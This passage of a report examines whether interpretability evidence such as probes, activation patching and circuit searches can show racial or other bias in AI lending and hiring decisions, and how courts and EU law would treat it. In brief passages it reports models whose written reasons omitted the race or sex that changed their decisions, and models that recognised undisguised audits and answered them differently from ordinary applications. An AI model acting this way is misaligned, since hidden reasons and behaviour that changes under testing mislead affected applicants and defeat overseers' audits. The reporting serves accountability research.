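The mortgage experiment found an internal difference but no gap in approvals. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied two smaller models that did treat groups differently. They invented applicants to 20 American universities and for 40 jobs, and varied the names. Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with White-associated names, 58% with Asian, 51.75% with Latino and 49.75% with Black. Llama 3.2 3B favoured other groups, hiring 83% of applicants with Asian-associated names and 50% of those with White-associated ones. Nguyen and Tan chose prompts on which the models showed a bias, so these figures don't indicate how common such bias is.

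Their measure of bias compares the four decisions for each set of qualifications, one per racial group, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0:

BiasScore = 100 × average standard deviation of the four decisions.

A set of qualifications scores 0 if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma's average for admissions was 13.54, so the name must have changed the outcome for between 27% and 31% of the sets of qualifications, compared with 1.5% of the mortgage pairs. Opposite errors do not cancel out in this measure, as they do in a comparison of approval rates.

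Nguyen and Tan then looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions in the activations that carries the effect of race. Their method, distributed alignment search, is a form of patching that replaces only part of an activation:

new activation = (original's part outside the subspace) + (other applicant's part inside it).

Suppose an activation were just two numbers and race affected only the second. Replacing the race information in one applicant's activation, (4, 1), with that from another applicant's, (2, −1), would give (4, −1). Training adjusts the subspace until this swap has the same effect on the decision as putting the other applicant's name on the original application. The final measure, interchange accuracy, is the share of new cases in which the two methods produce the same decision.

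Accuracy reached 85% for Gemma's admissions decisions and 84% for its hiring decisions, while Llama's best figures were 72% to 74%. The cases were balanced so that guessing would score about 50%. Swapping values gives better evidence about normal operation than steering at 40 times, because the swapped values come from real runs and have their normal size. But the subspace covers 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so it is not a single "race" direction, and names may convey other things, such as social class, that training could include in it.

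For a single disputed decision, the swap also adds little to the simpler test of changing the name, which anyone with access to the model can do. The swap's result differs from that test's in about one case in seven.

A subspace may be more useful for correcting a model. Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values inside the subspace with the average across all the groups:

| Model and task | BiasScore before | BiasScore after averaging | Change |
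|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | −58% |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | −38% |
| Llama, admissions | 14.20 | 9.58 | −33% |
| Llama, hiring | 26.79 | 37.84 | +41% |

Even in admissions, where Llama improved, one bias reversed. The model had favoured Asian-associated names over White-associated ones by 5.5 points, and afterwards it favoured White-associated names by 6. Deleting the subspace cut Gemma's BiasScore for admissions to 2.60, but in hiring the model then rejected everyone. Rejecting everyone gives a perfect score of 0, so the score can't be interpreted without the acceptance rate. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its BiasScore for admissions from 13.54 to 19.60.

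The subspace that Nguyen and Tan found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring, from 7.28 to 2.67. But when they put the applicant's details in a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging inside the same subspace cut the admission rate from around 40% to under 6% for every group. A subspace found with an auditor's template may therefore be useless on the form a bank or university uses.

### Real résumés and a stand-in for race

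*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on real résumés from people in information technology, with the names and pronouns changed. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. In a simple test, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When the prompt also included a company's name, locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. These gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men in every model that showed a bias. In tests of three commercial models, removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

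The researchers also examined the reasons that models gave for their decisions. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. For example, it recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams", whose skills from a government and military career it called transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because of that career. A lender or employer therefore can't use a model's written reasons to prove that race played no part in a decision. Nor is this pair enough to prove that race affected the decision, since the candidates differ in both race and sex. Separating the two effects would take four versions of the résumé, one for each combination of race and sex.

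To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks found one direction for race and one for gender by comparing average activations on a separate set of invented scenarios. For each direction u, they measured how far an activation v extends along it and moved that reading to the midpoint b between the two groups:

new v = v − (v·u − b) × u.

If the average readings for the two groups are 4 and 2, the midpoint is 3, and an applicant's reading of 4.5 is changed to 3. The researchers made this change for every token at every layer. In the four open models they tested, the remaining gaps were typically under one percentage point and always under 2.5.

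Karvonen and Marks's most useful experiment for a legal dispute involved colleges. They removed the candidates' names and added a line placing each candidate in a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. Holding the race direction at its midpoint removed most of this gap, even though they had derived that direction from other data. This suggests that the models were treating the college partly as a sign of race. The result could support a claim of unequal treatment where the employer says that it used only a neutral fact about education. Karvonen and Marks concede that a college also signals prestige and region, and that they can't isolate race as the only explanation.

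The correction has side effects that complicate its use as evidence. In the realistic setting, it raised Gemma-3-12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67% and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 73.2% to 69.5%. If the correction turns an applicant's refusal into an acceptance, the model may simply have become more lenient. An expert should therefore report how often the same correction changes decisions for applicants in each group.

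### Conditions nobody tested

The result of a matched-pair test holds only for the model, wording and type of application that the auditor used. For example, when Nguyen and Tan stated applicants' race outright instead of suggesting it through names, Gemma 2B's admission rate for White applicants fell from 62% to 18.75%, while its rate for Black applicants rose from 49.75% to 57%. An auditor who tested only with names would have found a bias towards White applicants and missed that the model favoured Black applicants when race was stated.

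The result also depends on the version of the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on over 24,000 pairs each. OpenAI's models favoured White candidates by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no gap in 2026. The wording of the job advert can also change the result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit disadvantaged those candidates.

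Models may also behave differently when a test is obvious. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only in the name. The models nearly always recognised undisguised audits. When comparing otherwise identical applications, they declared a tie whether the varying detail was race or a hobby. Finding no difference in such an audit is therefore weak evidence about ordinary applications. Being listed first also helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect measured in the study. A better test of a disputed refusal is to rerun the applicant's own file with only the name changed, using the original model version and template.

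Evidence from inside a model might point to biases that no test has yet triggered. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that adding demographic differences at sensitive layers does not systematically change outcomes. Such a rule would need to limit the size of the added differences, since large enough ones may change decisions in many models that treat people equally in practice. Karvonen and Marks tried to use the race- and gender-related features inside models to predict which models would become biased. They saw a suggestive correlation, but they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they could not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail. For now, signs of bias inside a model are a reason to run more matched pairs but cannot replace them.

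### Sensitive data and Article 4a

A matched-pair test needs names from different groups, but not the ethnicity of any real applicant. That information is needed to measure the effects of a neutral rule, which depend on who applies and where they live, and to check whether an ethnicity probe works on real applicants and not just on stereotypical names. In the United States, Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions, notably for home mortgages.

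The GDPR puts data revealing racial or ethnic origin in a special category that organisations may process only on limited grounds. The AI Act originally gave providers of high-risk systems a ground for processing it to find and correct bias. The amendments of July 2026 moved this ground to a new Article 4a and extended it to operators and to systems that are not high-risk. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that operators can also cause bias, and gives the example of software that assesses applications for public permits.

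The permission is exceptional and covers only what is strictly necessary. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page, an organisation that relies on it must meet all of these conditions:

- It cannot do the work effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
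- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The condition about synthetic data will often rule out using real ethnicity data to look for unequal treatment, because invented applications with different names may be enough. A bank has a better case for using real data when it investigates unequal effects, because it can't learn from invented applicants how many minority applicants live in district 1. The ban on sharing is a practical obstacle for probes, because a bank that rents its model could not use Article 4a to send applicants' ethnicity to the provider, even if only the provider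 can see the activations.

Sex is not on the GDPR's list of special categories, so a bank can test for sex discrimination without relying on Article 4a. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data.

The rules on deletion could also leave a claimant without evidence, because a bank might find a bias, correct it and erase the ethnicity data before anyone sues. Article 4a covers finding and correcting bias but not defending individual claims. A separate GDPR exception for data needed to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim may allow the bank to keep or collect data for a particular dispute.

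In January 2026, when the amendments were still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that sensitive data be used to find and correct bias only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, according to the National Law Review. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, lists the processing of special-category data among the areas where the final amendments weaken or complicate safeguards. Article 4a, which permits this processing, is meant to apply from the same date as the Act itself, so that providers can prepare for the high-risk rules. It lets an operator collect the data that would reveal an unequal effect, but the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have a separate duty to do so from December 2027.

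## Whether independent analysts reach the same explanation

In a dispute over a refused loan, the bank and the applicant may each hire an expert to examine the same network. Even competent experts may choose different baselines, replacement values or layers. If these choices lead them to different explanations, a regulator has little reason to rely on either. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often analysts searching for circuits reach different explanations in this way.

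### One task under 15,840 combinations of settings

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the task that Wang and colleagues had studied, in which the model must finish a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. An analyst who searches for a circuit has to choose:

- the formula that estimates how much each connection matters;
- how to replace the values of connections outside the circuit, for example with zeros or averages;
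- which altered sentences supply the replacement values;
- how to measure whether the circuit accounts for the model's behaviour;
- the cut-off that determines how large the circuit will be;
- the wording of the sentences;
- the random seed, which determines the sample of sentences.

Mahale used only options from published software and registered the plan before the main run. The options gave 18,480 combinations. One of the seven formulas crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the cut-off. The other 7,561 produced a result.

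A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV of the AI Act. The main version, meant for the people who oversee a system, lists which layers contribute most (early, middle or late) and the size of the circuit (sparse, moderate or distributed). The program produced nine different statements.

Mahale's "flip rate" is the probability that two analyses chosen at random give different statements:

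flip rate = 1 − (sum of n × (n − 1) over all statements) ÷ (N × (N − 1))

Here N is the number of analyses, and n is the number that gave a particular statement. Suppose ten experts examine one refused loan, and seven attribute the refusal to the applicant's debts, two to the district and one to income. The sum of n × (n − 1) is 7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 44, and N × (N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 44/90, or 51%. About half of all pairs of experts disagree, even though most experts attribute the refusal to debts.

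The proposed rule for filing uses the share of the commonest statement. A provider may file a statement if

share of the commonest statement ≥ 1 − tolerance.

With a tolerance of 20%, at least eight of the ten experts would have to agree, so the seven who blame the debts are not enough.

On GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%, far above the tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% that Mahale had set in advance. The two most common explanations also contradict each other. In 41.1% of the analyses, the model's behavior was attributed mainly to a distributed circuit in early layers, and in 28.5%, to a sparse circuit in late layers.

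The circuits themselves had little in common. Mahale measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap across pairs was 4%. Two circuits of 200 connections each would have that overlap if they shared about 15.

### How circuit size affects the result

The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, out of 32,491 in the whole model, and much of the disagreement came from these differences in size. Mahale therefore recalculated the flip rate in several ways:

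| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Layers and size, all circuits | 73.2% |
| Layers and size, everyone measures success the same way | 59.4% |
| Layers only, all circuits | 57.3% |
| Layers and size, circuits of equal size | 27.5% |
| Layers only, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |
| Simplest statement for an affected person, all circuits | 39.5% |

When circuit size was held fixed and left out of the statement, two analyses still identified different layers 27% of the time, averaged over very different cases. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, perhaps only because they include so much of the network. At each smaller size, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed about layers and size.

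The statement for an affected person identifies the part of the input that mattered, which is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. Its simplest form has only two versions, so its flip rate of 39.5% is close to the practical maximum of about 50%. When Mahale allowed four versions, the rate rose to 66%.

The searches did better than chance. At equal sizes, the discovered circuits had a flip rate of 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for circuits chosen at random. When sizes were not matched, the random circuits looked more consistent, because a large random circuit touches every part of the model and always produces the same statement.

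A third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits got about 51% of the sentences right, which is little better than guessing if the test is which of two names scores higher. No careful expert would offer such a circuit as an explanation, so the headline figure probably overstates how much careful experts would disagree. The circuits were also spread unevenly across the measures, because 99.7% of the combinations produced a circuit under one measure and only 22.1% did under another.

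The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale names this as the limitation most likely to change the result. As of the August 2026 version, a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of a different design, was registered but not yet run. Mahale promises to report it whatever the outcome.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, who also develops Glassbox, a toolkit that uses similar methods to draft Annex IV documentation. Finding that such evidence is unstable does not obviously help sell the toolkit, but its advertised features also include a "stability suite", which would be more valuable if regulators adopted a rule like the one Mahale proposes.

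### Several circuits for one behaviour

One reason analysts may disagree is that several circuits may fit a network's behaviour equally well. The lender's network in the earlier example refuses anyone with missed payments or heavy debts. For an applicant with both, a search program might remove the missed-payments unit first. The refusal stands, so the program discards that unit. It then has to keep the debts unit, because removing both would produce an approval. A program that tried the units in the opposite order would keep missed payments and discard debts. Two experts who used these programs would each have a circuit that reproduces the refusal, but the circuits would share no units.

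*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether explanations of networks are identifiable by the field's own criteria. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The researchers trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found 85 circuits that perfectly reproduced one network that computed "one or the other but not both". A single circuit could also have several interpretations, and a single network could match several different algorithms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of valid explanations in these experiments grew dramatically with network size. More careful work would not remove this kind of disagreement, because all the competing explanations pass the tests.

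### Faithfulness scores that depend on the test

Comparing how faithfully each expert's circuit reproduces the model may not settle which explanation is better, because the score depends partly on how the researcher runs the comparison. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found, in Mahale's summary, that existing methods for measuring faithfulness are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes.

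Suppose an expert's circuit for the toy bank's refused applicant contains every connection that matters except the one from debts to h2. To test the circuit, the expert fills in the missing connection with the value from someone who owes 10,000. Then h2 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the score is 2 − 1 = 1, and the circuit wrongly approves the loan. Many researchers use a more lenient test, in which a part that belongs to the circuit keeps all its outgoing connections. Debts also feed h1, which is in the circuit, so the missing connection gets its true value back. The score is then 0, and the circuit appears perfectly faithful.

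Makou and colleagues measured this difference in real language models and found that the lenient test raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by 22 to 85 percentage points. An expert who reports that a circuit is 95% accurate therefore has to say which connections were active during the test.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has a similar history. Lan and colleagues recount that a researcher later retested it with another procedure and recovered only a fraction of the original gap between the two names' scores. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the figures and posted the result in a forum comment, so an auditor who read only the published paper would not know about it.

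### Different circuits with the same function

Two experts with different circuits may also be describing the same calculation. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. They ran the task with words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and with a mixture. In each of five models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, they searched for a circuit three times under each of these five conditions.

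Repeated searches with words from the same frequency band found circuits that differed almost as much as the circuits for rare and common words did. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%. The difference between circuits for rare and common words is therefore weak evidence that the model handles those words differently.

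The researchers then tested each band's circuit on the other bands. Connections that the program found for only one band improved results on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. Connections that appeared under at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two rules. Depending on the first token, the network had to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In these networks, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller experiment on grammar produced the same general result as the copying task. But the method does not distinguish between positions in the text, so it could miss a case where the model uses the same connection at different places.

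A regulator who receives different circuits from two experts should ask each expert to run the other's circuit on their own test cases. If both circuits work equally well on both sets of test cases, their differences may not matter to the legal case.

Mahale argues that this cannot explain the results on GPT-2 small, because those circuits did not get the same sentences right. Any two circuits agreed on 60% of the sentences, counting a sentence as agreement if both got it right or both got it wrong. To allow for chance, Mahale used Cohen's kappa:

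kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The result was 0.015.

This answers the objection only in part. The smallest circuits hardly perform the task, so their unrelated answers are unsurprising. The largest get about 95% of the sentences right, and kappa can mislead at that level. Two circuits that each get 95% right and make unrelated mistakes have a kappa of 0, yet they agree on 90.5% of sentences and could still be doing nearly the same job.

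Makou and colleagues also used one search method with one set of settings for each model, and their circuits for the larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the settings and accepted much weaker circuits. Together, the studies suggest that experts will often find different circuits for the same mechanism even when they follow the same procedure, and may also describe different mechanisms when their procedures differ.

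### Two peer-reviewed accounts that conflicted

Published papers have disagreed in this way. Lan and colleagues describe two papers (Chughtai et al., 2023; Stander et al., 2024) on how small networks learn group operations, which are rules from abstract algebra for combining two elements into a third, as addition combines two numbers. Both papers had passed peer review and seemed credible, but they gave contradictory accounts of the mechanism. In 2025, Wu and colleagues brought the two accounts under one framework. Both turned out to be partly correct, but nobody could compare them directly because the experiments had used different methods.

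Researchers had full access to these networks, which perform an exact mathematical task, and still took about two years to resolve the conflict. A bank normally has one month under the GDPR to explain a decision. Its model is also far larger, and there is no mathematical definition of what it should do with an application.

### What could make analysts agree more often

Experts could agree on their settings before they see any results. This would prevent an expert from trying many combinations and presenting the one that suits the client. In Mahale's grid, however, fixing the most influential setting alone, the measure of success, still left a flip rate of 59.4%. Fixing the random seed alone lowered the rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

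A standards body could also easily standardise the wrong thing. The method of replacing values, together with the altered sentences that supply them, accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, while the measure of success accounted for less than 1%. A body that looked only at the circuits would fix the replacement method and leave most of the disagreement between statements unresolved. Experts who fix every setting will agree more often, but their shared answer may be wrong.

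A null baseline is a test of the method on something that should give no meaningful result, such as a network with random weights or a circuit chosen at random. If the method produces an equally convincing explanation there, we have little reason to trust its explanation of the real network. Makou and colleagues compared each of their circuits with 100 random ones of the same size, and theirs performed better every time.

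They also recommend repeating the search at least three times, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments. But repetition takes a lot of computing time. Finding their 75 circuits took about 736 hours on graphics processors, or roughly ten hours each, even though their largest model is about a ninth the size of the one in the mortgage experiment.

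Mahale proposes that the provider report the variation in every filing. The provider would list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. It would then calculate the flip rate and the share of the most common statement, and report how many combinations produced no circuit. The rule is practical because the regulator does not have to decide which settings are correct.

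The rule has two weaknesses. The provider draws up the list of settings, so it can leave out unfavourable ones. Vague statements also get higher shares. On GPT-2 small, the most common statement for an affected person had a share of 72.9% when there were two possible versions and 48.8% when there were four. The statement "the application influenced the decision" would have a share of 100%, but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

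Shared benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same tasks. *MIB* (2025), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, is the best-known benchmark for circuits and similar methods. A method with a good average score on it can still do badly on other tasks. According to Makou and colleagues, a version of a gradient-based method called EAP-IG has the best average on MIB. On their own copying task, however, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the larger models, while circuits of the same size from an older method recovered 79% to 99%. A lender would need a benchmark of loan decisions with known causes, for instance from models deliberately trained to penalise a district.

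Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop common auditing guidelines. Besides the advice on patching and on feature recall mentioned earlier, their examples include:

- testing an explanation on altered inputs and on data that the analyst did not use to find it;
- using random or complete samples instead of hand-picked cases, and reporting failures;
- running the method on null baselines;
- following a probe with an intervention;
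- testing steering on varied benchmarks.

Under the second point, an expert explaining a refused loan would have to disclose how many similar applications they had examined and how many of those the explanation failed for.

These are high-level examples, and Lan and colleagues say that nobody should adopt or trust an auditing system until researchers have tested it in practice. They also warn that a study can pass a checklist and give a false sense of rigour. They propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and turn the lessons into guidelines that others can revise. The platform would also record which claims depend on which experiments, so that an auditor could see which claims are in doubt when an experiment fails. Biology and medicine already have standards for reporting experiments and grading evidence, but this platform does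 not yet exist. Its success would depend on researchers volunteering their time.

### Whether narrower tests are more stable

A legal dispute rarely requires a complete circuit. The applicant wants to know whether ethnicity or the district changed the result, and an expert can test this by swapping one named trait, either in the application or in the activations. Experts will probably agree more on such a test, because they do not have to search for a circuit or decide how large it should be. For example, two experts who rerun the toy bank's network with the district set to 0 will both get a score of 1.

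Neither Mahale nor Makou and colleagues compared the stability of narrow tests with that of open-ended searches. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Makou and colleagues swapped internal values between two copying prompts. Swaps between rare and common words worked about as well as swaps between words in the same frequency band, differing by at most 0.4 percentage points, even though the circuits for these words looked different. This suggests that a specific question can have a stable answer even when the map of the network is not stable. But the researchers followed one procedure throughout, so the experiment does not measure how far different experts would agree.

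Narrow tests also leave room for choice. An expert testing for racial bias must choose the names, the layer and the direction that represents race. Nguyen and Tan found that Gemma 2B favoured White applicants when names suggested race and Black applicants when the application stated race directly. Two experts could therefore each run a sound test of "the effect of race" and report opposite results.

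Mahale's method could measure this directly. Researchers would swap the named trait in a set of applications under every defensible choice of names, wording, layer and replacement value, and report how often the answer changed. They would also have to compare that rate with chance, because experts who guessed would disagree less often on a question with two possible answers than on one with nine.

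## Presenting internal evidence to courts, regulators and affected people

Two experts can compare their results only if both can run the network and read its activations. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually receives only the model's answer, sometimes with scores for the most likely tokens. If the bank refuses an applicant, the model's provider holds the internal evidence about the refusal, even though it has had no dealings with the applicant.

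The bank can still answer many requests by rerunning altered applications through the provider's interface, but only while the provider keeps that version of the model available. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, mentions that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of each model it retires. Preserved weights don't help an applicant unless someone has a duty to run them. The bank can create that duty in its contract by requiring the provider to give notice before withdrawing a version, keep that version running while a claim is open, and run agreed tests on request.

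### Trade secrets

A provider may reply that its weights are a trade secret. Since the ruling on the refused phone contract, an authority or court decides how much of the allegedly secret material the applicant may see. The ruling covers third parties' secrets as well as the controller's, so it can apply to a provider. The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that national law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A threat to a secret can be taken into account, but it doesn't exclude the right of access in principle (datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*).

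The agency in the case computed its own scores, so the Court did not need to consider a bank that rents its model and has no weights to disclose. Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* predicts more questions about when and how controllers should consult an authority, and a heavier workload for the authorities. The authorities would also need staff who can analyse a network. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, a review of the legal and technical literature, reports warnings that strong transparency rights may achieve little if regulators lack that expertise.

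An authority could leave the weights with the provider. Its expert would send the provider a set of applications, with instructions to swap a named part of the activations, and ask only for the scores of A and B before and after each swap. If the ordinary interface returns scores, the expert can check the "before" scores independently. The expert would have to trust the provider for the "after" scores or watch its engineers run the test.

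American courts can order disclosure and restrict who sees the material, but they have disagreed about whether to do so for software. Afroze's *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* describes three disputes over programs that estimate how well a DNA sample matches a suspect. Courts in Pennsylvania (2012) and California (2015) declined to order the developers to disclose their source code. In 2021 a New Jersey appeal court required a developer to show its code to the defence under a protective order.

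An order for a neural network's source code would reveal little about how it makes decisions. The toy bank's code contains instructions to multiply, add and apply a ReLU, and it would be the same for a network that ignored the district. The file of weights determines who gets a loan, so a useful order would have to cover the weights and the replay record for the disputed decision.

### Disclosure under product liability law

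The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives some claimants a stronger right to evidence. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software and AI systems. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

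Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and the court can take measures to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, so a provider might have to do more than hand over a file of weights.

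As Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains, the claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. Article 10 helps with presumptions, which the defendant can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it owes.
- It also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. The preamble mentions products that lack legally required logging.
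- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

One of the preamble's examples of excessive difficulty is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant therefore may not need to patch or probe the system, but the provider may want to do so to rebut the presumption.

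Most refused applicants will gain nothing from these rules, because the Directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. According to its preamble, purely economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. Someone who became ill after software wrongly stopped their benefits might have a claim, but someone who was only refused a loan would not. The European Commission had proposed disclosure rules for a wider range of claims involving AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw them.

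Equality law gives more help to an applicant who suspects racial discrimination. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, if a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant. In a rejected job applicant's case in 2012, the Court of Justice held that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can count towards that presumption. A matched-pair test might therefore be enough to shift the burden, and the bank would then need evidence that ethnicity played no part.

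### Linking the evidence to the decision

Whoever produces the evidence has to show that it comes from the model and the record behind the disputed decision. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) describes a system built for this purpose. It classifies network traffic with decision trees, but its record-keeping would also suit a neural network. Engineers train and certify a model in one mode and can only run the certified model in the other, where the software checks the model's hash against the certified hash.

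The system also keeps a log of every step. A common way to protect such a log is hash-chaining, which computes each entry's hash partly from the hash of the entry before. If someone rewrites a June entry in September, every later hash stops matching. The chain doesn't reveal who made the change, and a custodian who controls the whole log could rebuild it from June onwards. An operator can guard against such a rebuild by regularly depositing the latest hash with an outsider.

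A model with a perfect chain of custody can still be faulty. Vela and Pellicer discovered that their certification software had always trained a classifier with only two classes, although the data had several. No benchmark exposed the mistake. On a recording of real traffic, the certified model labelled all the legitimate traffic malicious. After the repair, it recognised about 87% of that traffic as normal. A bank whose hashes match has shown that it is explaining the right network, but it must still show that its explanation is correct.

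### Applying the expert-evidence factors

In an American federal court, the judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert's findings. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury and is based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges assess reliability with factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) lists five: testability, peer review, error rates, standards for using the technique, and acceptance among scientists. A method can fall short on one factor and still be admissible.

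Suppose a language model refuses a minority applicant, and the applicant's expert offers two findings. A probe predicts applicants' ethnicity from the model's activations, and patching a "race subspace" with values from another applicant's run changes the model's answer from B to A.

Anyone with labelled applications can test the probe on applicants who were not in its training data. But this only tests whether ethnicity can be read from the network's activations, and the applicant has to prove that ethnicity affected the refusal. *Daubert* requires evidence to fit the question in dispute. In its example, astronomy can help a court decide whether a night was dark, but can't establish that a full moon made someone behave irrationally. A judge could likewise accept the probe as proof that the information was available to the network and exclude it as proof that the information caused the refusal.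 The patching result bears directly on cause. It also implies that changing the name on the application should change the answer too, which the other side can test.

Error rates are easier to establish for the probe than for patching. An expert can report the probe's false positives and false negatives for each group, provided that the test applications resemble the disputed one. Patching has no comparable figure, because nobody knows the true cause of a real refusal. Nguyen and Tan's swaps disagreed with an actual change of name in about one case in seven, but this measures agreement between two tests, not how often patching identifies the wrong cause. To measure that, researchers would have to count patching's mistakes on many lending models with known causes. If patching made no mistakes in n trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so 30 trials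 without a mistake would rule out only error rates above about 10%.

Both techniques have a long record of papers at peer-reviewed conferences, but the particular probe or subspace used in a lawsuit usually won't have been peer reviewed. Reviewers may also have studied a different model, and Afroze points out that the version in a published validation can differ from the one in use. If a provider keeps its model's weights secret, outside researchers can't repeat the analysis.

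Neither technique has a recognised standard for its use, and Lan and colleagues' checklist is only a proposal. By comparison, Singh and Devi describe a 2023 UK code that requires forensic laboratories to validate their methods and keep records that would let another competent person reproduce the work. An expert on activations could follow the same principle by recording the layer, the names, the replacement values and the criterion for success before running the test.

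Whether researchers accept internal evidence depends on the claim it is meant to support. They broadly accept that a well-controlled probe shows what information can be read from a network's activations, but few would accept it as proof that the model used that information. They accept patching as a causal test but disagree about which replacement values to use and how to handle self-repair. An opposing lawyer could read the expert a list of unsolved problems from the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which about thirty specialists wrote. This would do more damage in American states that still follow the older *Frye* test, where general acceptance is the main requirement.

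Rerunning the refused application under many names from each group does better on most of these factors. The other side can repeat it, the statistics for chance differences are standard, and economists have used the design for decades, so it would be a good test for an expert to present first. Patching could then address a question the reruns don't answer, such as whether the model uses a district only to check for fraud. Most courts in continental Europe have no jury to protect and no equivalent of Rule 702, so the same weaknesses would affect the weight the judge gives the evidence.

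### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert testifies, but it is less clear whether it applies when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. Some of the tools in earlier sections produce output that a party might use this way. For example, a natural language autoencoder might describe the activations behind a loan refusal as "concern about unstable income". A lender could offer that description as the model's reason, even though another model wrote it and such descriptions can contain made-up details.

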